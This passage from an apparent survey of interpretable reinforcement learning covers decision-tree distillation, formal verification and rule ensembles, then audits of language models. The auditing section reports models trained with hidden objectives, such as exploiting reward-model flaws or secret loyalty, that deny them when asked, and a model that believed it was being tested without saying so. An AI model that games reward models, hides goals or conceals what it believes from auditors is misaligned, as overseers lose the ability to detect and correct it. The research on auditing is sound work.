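where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the reward to expect if the network chooses. Suppose the racing car can expect 100 points on a straight road and 98 even after its worst action. The weight is 2. If an obstacle lies ahead and the worst action leaves only 10 points, the weight is 90, so VIPER draws that frame 45 times as often. The autoencoders that cost the Breakout agent half its score had no such weighting.

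Step 4 deals with compounding errors, because the tree learns from its own mistakes as well as from the states the network visits. Bastani and colleagues prove that with this weighting, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of the length, as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The proof covers a general version of the algorithm but not trees, for which VIPER relies on a rule of thumb.

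For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the original network did. DAgger, an older method without VIPER's weighting, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible balance of size and performance. The Pong tree also had an easier task than the network because it received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the screen.

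### What a proof can establish

A program can check a tree this simple in every situation instead of a sample. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a 31-node tree that plays a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games.

The aim was to prove that the tree never loses the game. The rules of the game and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the claim "a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps" becomes a long formula of linear inequalities. A solver called Z3 then searches for a starting position and speed that make the claim false. If none exists, the claim is true and applies again each time the ball returns, so it covers a game of any length.

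Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to catch that case. They then reran the check and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

This is the most complete answer in this literature to where a policy will fail. The fault did not show up in the 50 perfect games, and a prototype or a code would have revealed it only if somebody happened to look at a frame from that corner. But the proof covers only the tree, and although the original network didn't share this fault, Bastani and colleagues note that they have no way of knowing whether it has others.

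Proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the environment. There was no such model for real Atari Pong, so the researchers could only measure robustness, meaning how far the seven numbers can change before the chosen action changes. Measuring this took less than 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network playing from the same seven numbers, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. For a cart that must balance a pole while moving to the right, the researchers proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

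A proof about the racing car would need a model of how each stretch of track appears in the camera image, and with a prototype policy it would also have to cover the whole encoder. A small codebook policy without memory could be partly verified, since a program could check the action for every code but couldn't prove which frames receive which code. The encoder-free prototype policies of Akrour and colleagues look more promising, but nobody seems to have tried to verify one.

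### Where trees fail

Vamshi and Yang included VIPER in their 2026 comparison of prototype methods. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged walking task, VIPER's tree scored -92, while the original agent and their own prototypes both scored 312. On Lunar Lander, the tree scored -423, while the agent and the prototypes both scored above 200. They list no VIPER scores for Car Racing or Pong, which their agents play from pixels, and they describe VIPER as limited to low-dimensional settings.

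Those scores may reflect how the trees were trained as much as they reflect trees in general. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, that scored 4,014 points against the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to hold the whole policy in mind. A person could still follow a single decision, which would take about a dozen tests if the tree were balanced.

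### Measuring readability without people

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimate the effort of following a single decision from the time a computer needs to choose one action. They estimate the effort of reading the whole program from its size in bytes.

Both depend heavily on how the program is written, so Kohler and colleagues first "unfold" every policy into plain Python that lists each operation in order. For instance, a linear policy for a car in a valley becomes three weighted sums of position and velocity, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same result regardless of size.

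They made about 40,000 small copies of trained agents for 16 tasks, using linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree, and tiny neural networks. Trees were easier to follow than networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type was best on every task. A tree best balanced readability and reward in Pong, and a small network did in Lunar Lander. On the simple control tasks, which include BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, the copies almost always matched the original agents. This is another reason to be careful with VIPER's scores in Vamshi and Yang's comparison.

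The number of measurements in the state most influenced how readable a good policy could be. It accounted for 81% of the feature importance in a model that predicted time per action, and 36% in one that predicted program size. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 measurements, no copy could solve the game.

Kohler and colleagues also report that Pong required a minimum level of interpretability, because only fairly simple copies solved it. That can't be true of Pong policies in general, since the large network they copied plays it well. More likely, their more complicated copies had not learned the game properly.

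They tested no prototype or codebook policies, and their measure would score these poorly. PW-Net keeps the original encoder, so its unfolded program would contain nearly all of the original network plus the projections, and would score as less readable than the black box it wraps. The measure counts only arithmetic, so a prototype that can be shown as a picture of a left-hand bend would not improve the score. A short formula over latent numbers that nobody understands would score well, which is the case that Sokol and Vogt warned about. For an auditor, the measure is most useful for comparing policies whose inputs already have names.

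### Rules that add up

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, do without a network from the start. Their agent has a separate list of rules for each action, normally ten, and estimates the action's value by adding the weights of the rules that apply:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_i \beta_{a,i}\, \phi_{a,i}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if rule $i$ for action $a$ applies in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is the rule's weight. The agent takes the action with the highest total. During training, it repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight, looks for a better one and recalculates all the weights.

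Some rules are easy to understand. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and one rule subtracts 28.2 from "push right" whenever the car is rolling left. A reader can see that pushing right would brake the car and waste the momentum it needs.

Other rules make sense only when added to the rest. In blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to "stick" when the player holds at least 20, and another subtracts 0.538 when the dealer shows at least 9 and the player holds at most 20. A hand of 20 against a dealer's 9 meets both conditions, so the two rules add up to -0.189. Yang and colleagues read the negative rule as a hint that taking another card might be better. That would be poor play with a 20, but the agent's choice depends on all the rules for both actions. Someone who sees only the rule with the largest weight, or only the top prototype, can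 misread the decision.

With ten rules per action, the agent matched or came close to the best of four standard methods on most of the seven tasks. In Mountain Car, it scored -147.7 and the best standard method scored -147.5. But in Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers, it scored -21.5 and a plain table of values scored 10.6. Yang and colleagues blame the fixed number of rules for this gap. All seven tasks are tiny compared with those of the other agents here. The only evidence that people can read the rules is the worked examples, since there was no user study.

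### Auditing a finished language model

Investigating a network after training doesn't reduce its performance, because the investigation doesn't change the network. Researchers test these investigations by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about flaws in the reward models that grade answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing what was there. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse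 with the model, did not find it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one model with one secret. The successful teams could also search training documents that described the flaws, and a real auditor might not have such documents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and denies it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with tools the researchers give it. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the target model, which requires no access to its internal states. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made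 auditing harder.

This result counts against expecting a readable stage to settle an audit. If varied questions expose a hidden behaviour better than inspecting the model's internals does, a codebook might add little to that search. But questioning works only while models' outputs reveal the behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and expects that outputs may reveal less in future.

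In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a hidden state of the model under study into a written description, and a second to turn the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. The design resembles a codebook autoencoder whose codes are ordinary words, except that the model under study never has to use the description.

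Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. On an auditing benchmark, agents with the translations did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the training data that had helped the teams in 2025. However, training rewards descriptions that the second model can use, and doesn't directly reward them for being true. They can therefore contain errors like the one in the decoded reasoning codes, where slices of pizza became party guests.

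According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

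Another way to check an agent is to read its network directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. If this is right, there would be less reason to add prototypes or codes, because the ordinary network would already have readable parts.

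### The methods side by side

| Method | What it tells an auditor | Performance cost | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype policies | Which examples raised or lowered each action | Little or none for most wrapped agents, large for some that learn prototypes while imitating | Simulated body with 17 joint controls; text model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Codebook policies | Which situations the policy treats alike; with quantized memory, what it remembers | None in Pong, about half the score in Breakout | Reasoning codes in a model with 8 billion parameters |
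| Distilled trees and programs | Why it acted, in named measurements; for small trees, proof of where it can fail | None in Pong from seven numbers, severe in some robot tasks | Tree of 9,757 nodes for a running robot; no solution for Seaquest |
| Rule ensembles | Which rules raised or lowered each action's value | Small on most tasks, large in Taxi | Small games and grids |
| End-to-end network, examined afterwards | Whether it hides a behaviour, and sometimes what it has left unsaid | None | Claude Opus 4.6 |

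The scales aren't directly comparable, because a text predictor's billion parameters and a simulated body's 17 joints are different kinds of quantities. The audits in the rows also had different goals. One method was used to prove that a paddle never misses, and another to discover a secret loyalty. Both audits count as successful, but neither method could have produced the other's result.

Nobody appears to have run the same audit on a prototype or codebook policy and on an end-to-end one. The closest attempt with agents is Vamshi and Yang's user study of a self-driving car, but the group without prototypes had no other way to investigate the car, so the study compared an explanation with no audit. The original network also seems to have driven the car in both groups' scenes, so the prototypes may not have described the policy that was driving. Kim and colleagues ran the same tests on prototypes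 and heat maps, but only with image classifiers.

Researchers could use AuditBench's method to make a fair comparison. They could plant the same faults in a prototype driving policy, a codebook policy and an ordinary one, then give the same investigators equal time with each. For the ordinary policy, the investigators should be free to use every tool that works on a trained network, including altered frames and translations of its hidden states. Comparing the number of faults found and false alarms raised for each policy would show how much the readable stage helped.
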